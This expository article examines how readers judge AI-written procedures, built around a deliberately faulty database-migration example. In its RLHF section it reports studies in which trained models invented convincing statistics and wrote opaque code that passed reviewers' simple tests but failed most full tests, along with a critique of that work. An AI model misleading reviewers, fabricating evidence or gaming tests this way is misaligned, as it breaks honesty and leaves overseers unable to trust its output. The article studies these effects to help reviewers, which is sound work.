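# Judging and Testing Machine-Written Procedures: What Readers Miss and How to Check What Works

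## Machine-written procedures and what it means for one to work

A procedure is an ordered set of steps for achieving a stated result. Recipes, laboratory protocols, first-aid instructions, work plans and lists of server commands are all procedures. Until recently people wrote nearly all of them, and the writers had usually done the task or could ask someone who had. AI language models now write procedures on request, in seconds and on almost any subject. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the result. A reviewer is someone who makes that decision by reading the text.

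A language model is a program that computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. In the first phase of training, it does this on an enormous body of existing writing. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that even small models beat people at this task. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent ones. Some training also runs the computer code a model writes and rewards code that passes tests. Most everyday procedures have no such automatic check, and even a model trained extensively on code may never have run the particular commands it has just written. A well-written procedure is therefore not evidence that anyone has tried the steps.

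Chang and colleagues scored the procedures that Olmo, a family of open models, wrote at successive stages of training. A tenth of the way through its first training phase, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 produced the wrong number of steps only 1.2% of the time, but just 17% of its procedures were free of serious failures. By the end of the phase, the first figure had fallen to 0.6% and the second had risen to 32%. The scores came from an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the gap is wide enough to show that the model learned what a list of steps looks like long before it could reliably write sound steps.

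### An example: moving a shop's database

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants to move its database, which holds the products, customers and orders, to a new server. The shop uses PostgreSQL, a common open-source database program. The stated result is that the shop runs from the new server with every order intact. A model supplies these twelve steps:

1. Check that the new server runs the same version of PostgreSQL as the old one, or a newer one, and has twice the disk space that the database takes up.
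2. Create an empty database and a user account for the shop on the new server.
3. Set the new server to accept connections from the old server and from the shop's web server.
4. Test both connections.
5. Copy the data from the old database to the new one.
6. Put the shop into maintenance mode, so that it takes no new orders.
7. Read the log of the copy. If it contains an error, stop and reopen the shop on the old server.
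8. Enter the new server's address in the shop's settings.
9. Restart the shop's software.
10. Open three product pages and one customer account, and check that they load.
11. End maintenance mode, so that the shop takes orders again.
12. After seven days without errors, erase the old database.

Every sentence is clear, but the steps are in the wrong order. Step 5 copies the data while the shop is still open, and the shop doesn't close until step 6. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, its copying tool, pg_dump, captures the database as it stood when the copying began, so an order that arrives a minute later goes into the old database only. If the copy takes 40 minutes and the shop takes 30 orders an hour, 20 orders will be missing from the new server, plus any that arrive between the end of the copy and step 6.

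No step in the procedure reveals the loss. PostgreSQL's upgrade instructions advise users to make sure that nobody is updating the database before they back it up, and explain that updates would not damage the backup, but the changed data would be missing from it. The log in step 7 therefore shows no errors, the pages in step 10 load, and a week later step 12 destroys the only record of the missing orders. A rehearsal on a copy of the shop would expose the fault, but only if someone placed an order while step 5 was running.

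A reviewer who has seen continuous migrations may well find the faulty procedure familiar, because those also copy the database before stopping writes to it. Google Cloud's *Types of migration* describes both methods. In a one-time migration, the operator stops writes to the old database, copies it, then loads the copy. In a continuous migration, the old database stays open during the copy, the software keeps transferring later changes, and the operator stops writes only when it is time to switch. The shop's procedure copies first but omits the transfer of later changes that makes this order safe. The owner could fix it by swapping steps 5 and 6, which would close the shop during the copy, or by adding a step that transfers the late orders.

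### The parts of a procedure and the ways they fail

Industries in which a bad instruction can kill someone have long had manuals on how to write instructions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) is a thorough example. The department has since replaced it with industry standards, but it is still a convenient guide to what a complete procedure contains.

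A procedure begins with starting conditions, which are the permissions, tools, parts and equipment state that must be in place before work starts. Steps 1 to 4 of the shop's procedure establish most of these. Each step after that is a command with a verb and an object. Quantities should be given as numbers, so the guide recommends "Drain the tank at 10 gallons/minute" over "Drain the tank slowly". It also recommends a range of 75 to 85 degrees over "80 ± 5", which the user has to convert. Expected observations let the user compare what happened with what should have happened, as with the log in step 7 and the product pages in step 10. A stopping rule tells the user when to break off and what state to leave things in. Step 7 includes one, but step 10 doesn't say what to do if the pages fail to load.

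The order of the steps is the hardest part to inspect. One of the guide's questions for writers is whether a user can perform the procedure in the sequence written. For the shop's procedure the answer is yes, because a user can do step 5 and then step 6, but the result is wrong.

A faulty procedure is one that fails to bring about its stated result, or causes harm, when someone follows it as written under the stated conditions. Chang and colleagues use a similar test, which they call a critical failure: an omission, addition, contradiction or vagueness bad enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. Harmless differences from a model answer do not count. The common kinds of fault are these:

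- A missing step. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment and left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer.
- A wrong or missing quantity. Another model's instructions for glazed nuts in a slow cooker gave no cooking times and left the heat setting incomplete.
- A wrong order, as in the shop.
- An item that does not exist, such as an invented command option, menu entry or part number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty, which would explain why a model fills such a gap instead of leaving it open.
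- An unstated condition. The shop's twelve steps work perfectly if no customer happens to buy anything between the start of step 5 and the end of step 6.
- A poor fit to the local setting. PostgreSQL's upgrade instructions assume that the program sits in one particular folder, and warn readers to substitute their own. A procedure without that warning can be right in general and wrong on the machine in question.

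The list is incomplete. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), which presents a method for deliberately planting errors in procedures, also includes superfluous steps and steps replaced by a different plausible action. The kinds also overlap. The shop's fault could count as a wrong order, a missing step or an unstated condition, depending on how one would repair it, so counts of faults by kind probably depend a good deal on who classified them.

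Some evidence suggests that models have particular trouble with order. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow and asked twelve models to restore the sequence. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the exact original for 87% of two-step procedures, 63% of all procedures and 33% of those with nine steps or more. The test is harsh because its scoring made no allowance for steps that can change places without harm, and the model's answers for long procedures were usually close to the original. But even one swap can cause serious problems. For example, if a business copies its data before it stops taking orders, the copy can miss orders that arrive in between.

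### Reading well, seeming right and working

When the same model wrote whole procedures from scratch, an AI judge used by Rahmani and colleagues rated 92.1% of them valid. The judge compared each text with a reference version, and nobody carried out the procedures, so the figure doesn't measure how often the procedures work. The judge's verdict matched that of the majority of three human annotators in 82.5% of the cases where both gave one.

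Whether a procedure reads well, whether reviewers think it is right, and whether it works are three separate questions. The first is about fluency, which covers grammar, order on the page, layout and tone. The second can be answered by asking reviewers. To answer the third, someone has to carry out the procedure as written and compare what happens with a success criterion, an observable result fixed in advance. For the shop, a suitable criterion would be that every order in the old database also exists in the new one. The twelve steps read well and many reviewers might approve them, but they do not work. A system administrator's misspelt note with steps 5 and 6 swapped would work despite reading badly.

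Readers can easily mistake a coherent procedure for one that works. In early trials for *How2Everything*, Chang and colleagues asked people to mark critical failures in model-written procedures. Many annotators missed indisputable failures because the text read coherently, while others mistakenly marked every departure from the reference text as critical. Better training and a qualification test improved agreement between annotators, but it remained well short of complete.

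Those are the two mistakes open to any reviewer. A review has four possible outcomes:

| | The procedure is sound | The procedure is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| Reviewer rejects | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty procedures that reviewers accept. The false rejection rate is the share of sound procedures that they reject. The share of accepted procedures that are faulty depends on both rates and on how many of the procedures under review are faulty. For example, a reviewer who checks 100 procedures, 20 of them faulty, might accept 6 of the faulty ones and reject 8 of the 80 sound ones. The false acceptance rate is then 30% and the false rejection rate is 10%. Of the 78 accepted procedures, 6 are faulty, or about 8%. If half of the 100 procedures were faulty and both rates stayed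 the same, the reviewer would accept 60 procedures, and 15 of those, or 25%, would be faulty.

A single accuracy figure hides most of this. Someone who accepts everything unread is right 80% of the time on the first batch but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. To calculate either rate, someone must also know which procedures were faulty from a source other than the review itself. If that source is a panel's opinion, the rates measure agreement with the panel.

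### How small error rates add up

A procedure may also fail because a single step does. If each step works with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, then all *n* steps work with probability *p* to the power *n*. With steps that are each 99% reliable, twelve steps all succeed 89% of the time and fifty steps 61% of the time. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, or at 693 steps if each step is 99.9% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that once steps are already quite reliable, a small improvement in each allows a much longer task. For a twelve-step procedure to work 99% of the time, each step has to work about 99.92% of the time.

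*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems on long tasks, treats independence between steps as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. If each step is 99% reliable on its own, the procedure's success rate is highest when all the failures have one cause and fall in the same runs, as when one wrong password blocks everything. The whole procedure then works 99% of the time. The success rate is lowest when no two failures ever fall in the same run, because the chances of failure then add up to 12% for twelve steps and 50% for fifty. The true success rate for twelve steps therefore lies between 88% and 99%, and the formula's 89% is near the low end. For fifty steps the range is 50% to 99%, so the formula's 61% is a much weaker guide.

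The 99% figure is open to doubt because a step's reliability can depend on the steps before it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. An AI annotator traced each failure to its origin. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the typical delay before it became visible was another 67% of the run. Until then, later steps relied on a false premise. However, a failed step need not make the whole procedure fail, since a user who notices a mistyped address can correct it after a short delay. The study's runs were all by AI agents, and a person following a printed list may catch more errors or fewer.

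The closest evidence for written procedures again comes from Chang and colleagues. Across seven models, with the topic held constant, the odds that the AI judge would find no critical failure fell by about 20% with each additional step. For GPT-5, the strongest of the seven, they fell by 15%. These figures can't be used as a measure of per-step reliability, because tasks that need more steps also tend to be harder.

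This arithmetic doesn't account for the fault in the shop's procedure. The copy in step 5 and the closure in step 6 both succeed. Even if all twelve steps were 100% reliable, the shop would still lose orders whenever a customer bought something during the copy. To find this kind of fault, a reviewer has to ask at each step what the earlier steps have ensured. In this procedure, no step before step 5 ensures that orders have stopped.

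## How wording, length and stated confidence affect a reader's judgement

Asking at each step what the earlier steps have ensured is slow, so readers often judge a procedure by how easily it reads. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency", and their experiments suggest that people partly mistake this ease for truth. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out strongly or weakly from a white background. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance would predict and the fainter ones true about half the time, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

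Clear, orderly writing is a reasonable sign that a procedure works when a person wrote it. Someone who has moved a database before can usually describe the move clearly and in order, while someone who hasn't tends to leave gaps or stay vague. People also rarely take the time to write clear instructions they know to be useless. The sign is not reliable for a language model, which writes clear, orderly text even on subjects where its procedures fail, as Olmo did in Chang and colleagues' tests.

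Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Plausibility as Failure* that people treat the tone, fluency and length of a chatbot's answers as signs of expertise, especially under time pressure. They cite earlier psychology research, including a 2009 paper by Alter and Oppenheimer. Most experiments on these cues use answers, advice or program code, so their results apply to procedures only by analogy.

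### Assertive tone

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes an experiment that is more relevant to procedures than most, because some of its prompts were how-to questions from wikiHow. The others asked for news summaries and product descriptions. The researchers gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Paid annotators, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers also marked a smaller set of answers themselves, more carefully.

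The annotators reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers reported them in 24.6%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for the cautious answers, and 4.3% and 20.3% for answers written with no instruction about tone. The researchers therefore reported errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the annotators reported them less than a third as often.

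Tone may not explain the whole gap. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong or to check. The researchers also concede that their own markings were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, and current ones make different errors. But the experiment found a weakness in readers, and there is no obvious reason to think that a confident tone has since stopped influencing them.

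In the experiment, one sentence of hidden instruction was also enough to change a model's tone. The cautious and assertive versions of Command 52B, one of the models, differed only in that sentence. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, which the instruction didn't mention, the cautious version replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. The assertive version began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe.

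Tone could still be useful if models sounded more assertive when they had better grounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, which judged whether political statements were true, explained each judgement and scored its own certainty. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive the explanations sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of explanations in a follow-up survey, the correlation was only about 0.15. The figure of 0.3 is probably fairer, because the survey included explanations that the researchers had rewritten to sound more or less assertive, which would weaken any natural link. It suggests that tone carries a little information about the model's certainty,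 and less about whether the answer is right, since models can be certain about wrong answers.

### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied length and stated confidence separately. They had three models answer multiple-choice or trivia questions, then explain the answers in nine styles that combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The median length of GPT-3.5's explanations was 115 words for the long ones and 34 for the short ones. The briefest explanations gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. Then 179 people read these texts and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

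Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability can be measured by how often a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with guessing scoring 50%. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no real difference.

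A cue that raises a reviewer's confidence in sound and faulty procedures alike makes them reject fewer sound ones but accept more faulty ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts 30% of faulty procedures and rejects 10% of sound ones, and longer explanations change these rates to 45% and 5%. In a batch of 20 faulty and 80 sound procedures, the reviewer now accepts 9 faulty ones instead of 6 and 76 sound ones instead of 72, so correct decisions rise from 86 to 87. Anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the longer explanations had helped.

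Length may also mislead readers of procedures because the longer procedures in Chang and colleagues' data were more likely to contain a critical failure. If readers find a longer list of steps more reassuring, as they do a longer explanation, their confidence rises with the risk of failure. However, Hosking and colleagues' annotators preferred longer answers only until the text began to repeat itself.

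### Citations, layout and the overall impression

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier work in which users tended to trust answers with references, even when the sources were irrelevant or invented. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references.

Oliveira and colleagues saw the same tendency even in three academics in communication technology, who assessed four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts in three rounds. The academics often rated answers with more references as more credible, including some answers whose links were broken or off topic. Some prompts asked about things that did not exist. In response to one, Gemini described the outcomes of an AI summit in Brussels that never took place and cited respectable documents on related subjects. Each document was real, so a reader who checked only that the links worked would have found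 nothing wrong.

One prompt in the study asked for a plan for getting to a meeting by public transport, which is close to a procedure. DeepSeek's plan allowed spare time before the train left but none between arrival and the meeting. The evaluators' marks were mostly positive. On relevance, one gave the lowest score because the plan had no actual train timetable, another gave a middling score for a similar reason, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

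The evaluators also merged separate criteria. They sometimes judged how detailed or up to date an answer was when asked whether it was correct, and judged consistency when asked about relevance. A form with ten questions can therefore record the same overall impression ten times. Oliveira and colleagues report that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. However, the form and the type of question also changed in every round, so the trend could have several causes, and three evaluators are far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

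Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect with many more people. They sometimes showed annotators an answer to a different prompt. The annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgement of unrelated qualities, and a good one can presumably do the same.

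The evidence on layout is less direct. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators judged dense, formally structured answers to be complete, but the study did not vary layout on its own. In a procedure, the numbering deserves particular suspicion because it makes any order look deliberate. Readers would probably question the timing of the shop's twelve steps more if the steps were written as a loose paragraph.

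### Expressions of doubt

Hedged wording might make people more careful. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested this in a pre-registered experiment, with the plan fixed in advance, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. According to the paper's summary on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, overreliance also fell and people's own answers were more accurate.

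Expressing doubt helps readers only if the doubt falls mostly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues could arrange this by using the probability that a model computes internally for each answer. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60% on the same measure, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had computed.

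The researchers then simulated better wording by keeping only the cases in which it happened to match the probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. Readers in these cases were better at telling right answers from wrong, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, apparently because they did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. This limitation matters less for a reviewer of procedures, who can send a doubtful procedure to an expert or have it tested without having to write a better one.

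When "I'm not sure" comes before a twelve-step procedure rather than a one-line answer, the reader can't tell which step to check. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of long answers still have to work out which uncertain parts matter for their task and what to do about them.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks at several levels of detail in a large experiment. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors. Marks on relations, a coarser unit, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. The study suggests that people may have used the marks as a substitute for checking. On this evidence, a procedure with its doubtful words highlighted could get less scrutiny than one without highlights, particularly in the unhighlighted parts.

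### When readers can judge the content

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that tone had a much smaller effect. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot about five common problems. Ten replies were accurate and five were not, and they also differed in tone and in whether they carried a disclaimer. Accuracy predicted trust most strongly, with inaccurate replies rated about two points lower on a seven-point trust scale. Age, gender, confidence in understanding health information and previous use of chatbots made no clear difference.

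People still accepted some of the bad advice:

| Inaccurate advice about | Intended tone | Agreed it was accurate | Neutral | How confident it sounded (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 11.3% | 12.2% | 4.0 |
| A child's high fever | Confident | 17.4% | 11.3% | 4.0 |
| A rash | Confident | 21.7% | 20.0% | 4.0 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27.0% | 31.3% | 3.9 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 35.7% | 22.6% | 4.3 |

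Readers agreed most with the two tentative replies, the opposite of what Hosking and colleagues' result would predict. But the replies differed in much more than tone. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the symptom, saying heartburn is never dangerous. The headache reply suggested that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration, and recommended rest and water. Many people would find the headache reply more plausible in any tone. Denecke and Gabarron did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers, so their data can't separate the effects of each, and they describe the results as exploratory.

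The last column of the table gives another reason to doubt the result for tone. It shows how confident people thought the replies sounded. Among the accurate replies, those meant to sound confident averaged 5.4 and those meant to sound tentative averaged 5.3. Among the inaccurate replies, the averages were 4.0 and 4.1. The ratings therefore followed accuracy and hardly reflected the intended tone. An AI tool had written the replies, and the researchers did not check that the tones differed. People may also have rated confidence from their overall opinion of the advice, much as Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators did with their criteria. Either way, the study is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter.

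The result for accuracy has other limits. The researchers judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician or a clinical guideline. All participants saw the replies in the same order. They also reported what they would do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they would do with a sick child at home.

Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The share who said they would ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to about 88% for the eight without. The 89% came from the dangerous advice about heartburn, which may itself have prompted people to seek another opinion. The disclaimers varied in wording, from a general note that the advice did not replace a professional opinion to a direct request to consult a doctor. A disclaimer tied to a specific danger might work better than a general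 one, but this study can't show whether it does.

Differences in what readers knew may explain the apparent conflict with the earlier experiments. Most adults have some idea of whether to ignore chest pain. Steyvers and colleagues' participants answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, and most didn't know enough to answer them alone. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Wording probably has the most influence when readers can't judge the content, although neither study tested this directly. If so, a confident tone is more likely to mislead the shop's owner than a database administrator. But even on familiar ailments, between 11% and 36% of people agreed with each piece of bad advice.

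### How training on approval can make errors more convincing

The cues described so far are more troubling because training can reinforce them. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If raters mistake assertiveness or length for quality, training can make the answers more assertive or longer whether or not they improve.

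In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected reviewers' judgement. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on their own test inputs. The researchers knew the right answers and compared reviewers' decisions on outputs from before and after training.

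| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three conditions. The reviewers also kept up their effort. In the question task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

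The researchers' examples suggest why reviewers missed the errors. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions looked more relevant. In one case, a reviewer agreed with a wrong answer and gave the model's made-up statistics as the reason. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often.

In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so reviewers gave up tracing the logic and relied on a few simple tests, which the code often passed. One program passed every test that its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the reviewer's first test. Text that is hard to read, like fluent text, can therefore gain acceptance if the difficulty leads the reviewer to use a weaker check.

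Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later seriously challenged the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good, not whether it was true. The model being trained did receive the passage, but the code cut it so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can gain much more by inventing persuasive arguments than by reading carefully.

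Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in the question-answering condition that used chatbot users' preferences. They supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, as in the original set-up, accuracy stayed close to chance. The full passages therefore account for much of the improvement.

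*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues defending their design. They argue that many companies shorten texts during training to save computing power, and that withholding the passage imitates human raters who have no time to check long documents. Both points have some force, but a set-up in which most questions are unanswerable is a poor guide to ordinary training, and the original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary.

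The critique does not overturn two parts of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human reviewers, so they did not challenge the finding that experienced readers accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when these came with persuasive arguments. Their objections to the programming result were milder. The code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which could have encouraged dense programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Programming is also the more relevant task for a reviewer of procedures, since a program is a set of steps for a machine.

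It is much less clear how far the result applies to current models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the repeat measured its accuracy but not whether people accepted its remaining errors. A better model makes fewer errors, but the rest may be harder to spot. A reviewer therefore can't assume that either the 65.1% or the improvement to 72% applies to the model that wrote the procedure.

### What to discount and what to use

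A reviewer should give almost no weight to a confident tone, a long explanation, the number of references or a general disclaimer, because a model can supply all of these as easily for a faulty procedure as for a sound one. If they were added to the shop's twelve steps, the copy would still come before the closure of the shop.

Visible defects deserve much more weight. A quantity without a unit, a tool that no earlier step mentions or two steps that contradict each other may be enough to show that a procedure won't work as written. The absence of such defects, as in the shop's procedure, is much weaker evidence that a procedure will work, because models are good at avoiding the defects that readers notice first.

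Specific details are valuable because someone can check them. A reviewer can look up whether a named command option exists or whether a manual supports the step it is cited for, but "Adjust the settings as needed" gives them nothing to look up. As the reviewer who believed the invented statistics discovered, a precise detail is no more trustworthy than a vague one until someone has checked it.

When a model expresses doubt about a particular step, that step is also worth checking. If the model had said it wasn't sure what happens to orders that arrive during step 5, the owner would have known what to check. The lack of such a remark shouldn't reassure a reader, because a model's wording only loosely reflects its certainty.

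The order in which a reviewer works may also matter. In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when the same people had looked for errors first. This may be partly because people keep their answers consistent, but listing the faults before forming an overall verdict takes no extra work.

Reviewers can test whether they are judging a procedure's content by taking any step that seems right and trying to say what would make it wrong. An administrator might say that step 5 would be wrong if orders were still coming in. An owner who can't think of an answer is probably relying on the wording and needs help from someone who can.

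## How often people accept faulty plans and advice

Researchers have rarely asked people to judge a machine-written procedure and then carried it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closest. In that study, 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the plans were perfect and three had flaws.

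About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent started. Within each half, some could step in during execution to correct or replace an action, while the rest had to accept whatever the agent did. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

### Trust in perfect and flawed plans

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5. They called trust "calibrated" when a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Trust was calibrated in only 3% to 27% of cases on the three tasks with flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and in 75% to 97% of cases on the three with perfect plans.

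Both ranges reflect people's trust in nearly every plan. Someone who trusts all six plans without reading them is right about the three perfect ones and wrong about the three flawed ones, and so scores 50%, which was also the participants' average.

The habit is easiest to see among the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor step in, because they all judged the agent's original text:

| Task | Plan's rating (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
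|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a perfect one. (The paper's abstract warns that users can easily "mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. The results make clear that this means misplaced trust, not too little of it.)

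In this study, a plan rated as flawed could still lead to a correct outcome. Participants predicted whether the outcome would be correct, but the measure compared their answers with the plan's quality rating. The credit-card plan had a rating of 3, yet the agent repaid the card correctly 78% of the time. Most people who trusted that plan were therefore right about the outcome, but the measure counted them as wrong.

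The currency plan is a cleaner test because it never worked unless someone edited it. Among the people who couldn't edit it, 89% of one group and 80% of the other trusted it, so these are false acceptance rates in the strict sense. The user had asked for two transactions, and the plan put both into one numbered step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left a transaction out. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a reader who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong, since a person who took the same plan to a bank would probably have made both exchanges. The rates cover only this one fault, which was rather hard to see, and more people might have noticed a more obvious one.

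The three flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, which makes it harder to separate the effects of a plan's quality and its subject. But people who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, so the risk is unlikely to explain why so many trusted the flawed plans.

### Editing a plan and watching it run

Being able to edit a plan made no difference to how well people judged it overall, although He and colleagues had expected it to make them read more critically, as programmers do when they look for a bug. In all four groups, people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a faulty one in only 50% or 51% of cases.

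Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their changes helped a little with the currency plan, which then worked 10% to 13% of the time, but made all three perfect plans worse on average. The agent set the alarms correctly in 89% to 95% of cases when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when people could. The true harm may be slightly greater, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Other participants hardly engaged with the text, including one who wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

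A corrected procedure is in effect a new one, so it needs checking too. If the shop's owner moved step 6 ahead of step 5 but also deleted step 4 because it looked redundant, the new procedure would save the late orders but might leave the servers unable to connect.

Even with a perfect plan to follow, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a usable action at some step. Reviewing the plans could not have prevented these failures, because the plans were already correct. The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model, and current agents follow instructions far more reliably, so a third is not a good estimate for them.

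People can also miss a failure while it happens, as the Japan trip task shows. The agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in, the success rate rose from about 6% to only 23%, so most of them let the wrong itinerary through. After the execution, participants also said whether they trusted the result. They were right in only 28% to 42% of cases for this task, and in 64% across all six tasks. That is better than their 50% for plans, but still poor for people who had just seen the outcome.

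### Plans that a reader can trace

People may judge plans better when they have everything they need to check them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. A patient reader can check these plans by tracking each ball. Half of the plans GPT-4o wrote were wrong, and people judged 76% of its plans correctly. The plans from a conventional planning program were all correct, and people accepted 88% of them.

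The 76% is well above the 50% in He and colleagues' study, where half of the original plans were also flawed. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the puzzle has no hidden conditions. A reader judging the shop's procedure has to know how a database copy treats orders that arrive while it runs, which the twelve steps don't mention.

Chen and colleagues also tested two features that might help, one of which was an explanation with each plan. People judged 88% of GPT-4o's plans correctly with explanations and 76% without them, a statistically significant difference. But each explanation stated whether the plan was right, and people read it before deciding. Without explanations, they decided before learning the answer. The result therefore shows mainly that people usually believe an accurate verdict. It is weak evidence about explanations from the model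 that wrote a faulty plan, since that model may not detect the fault.

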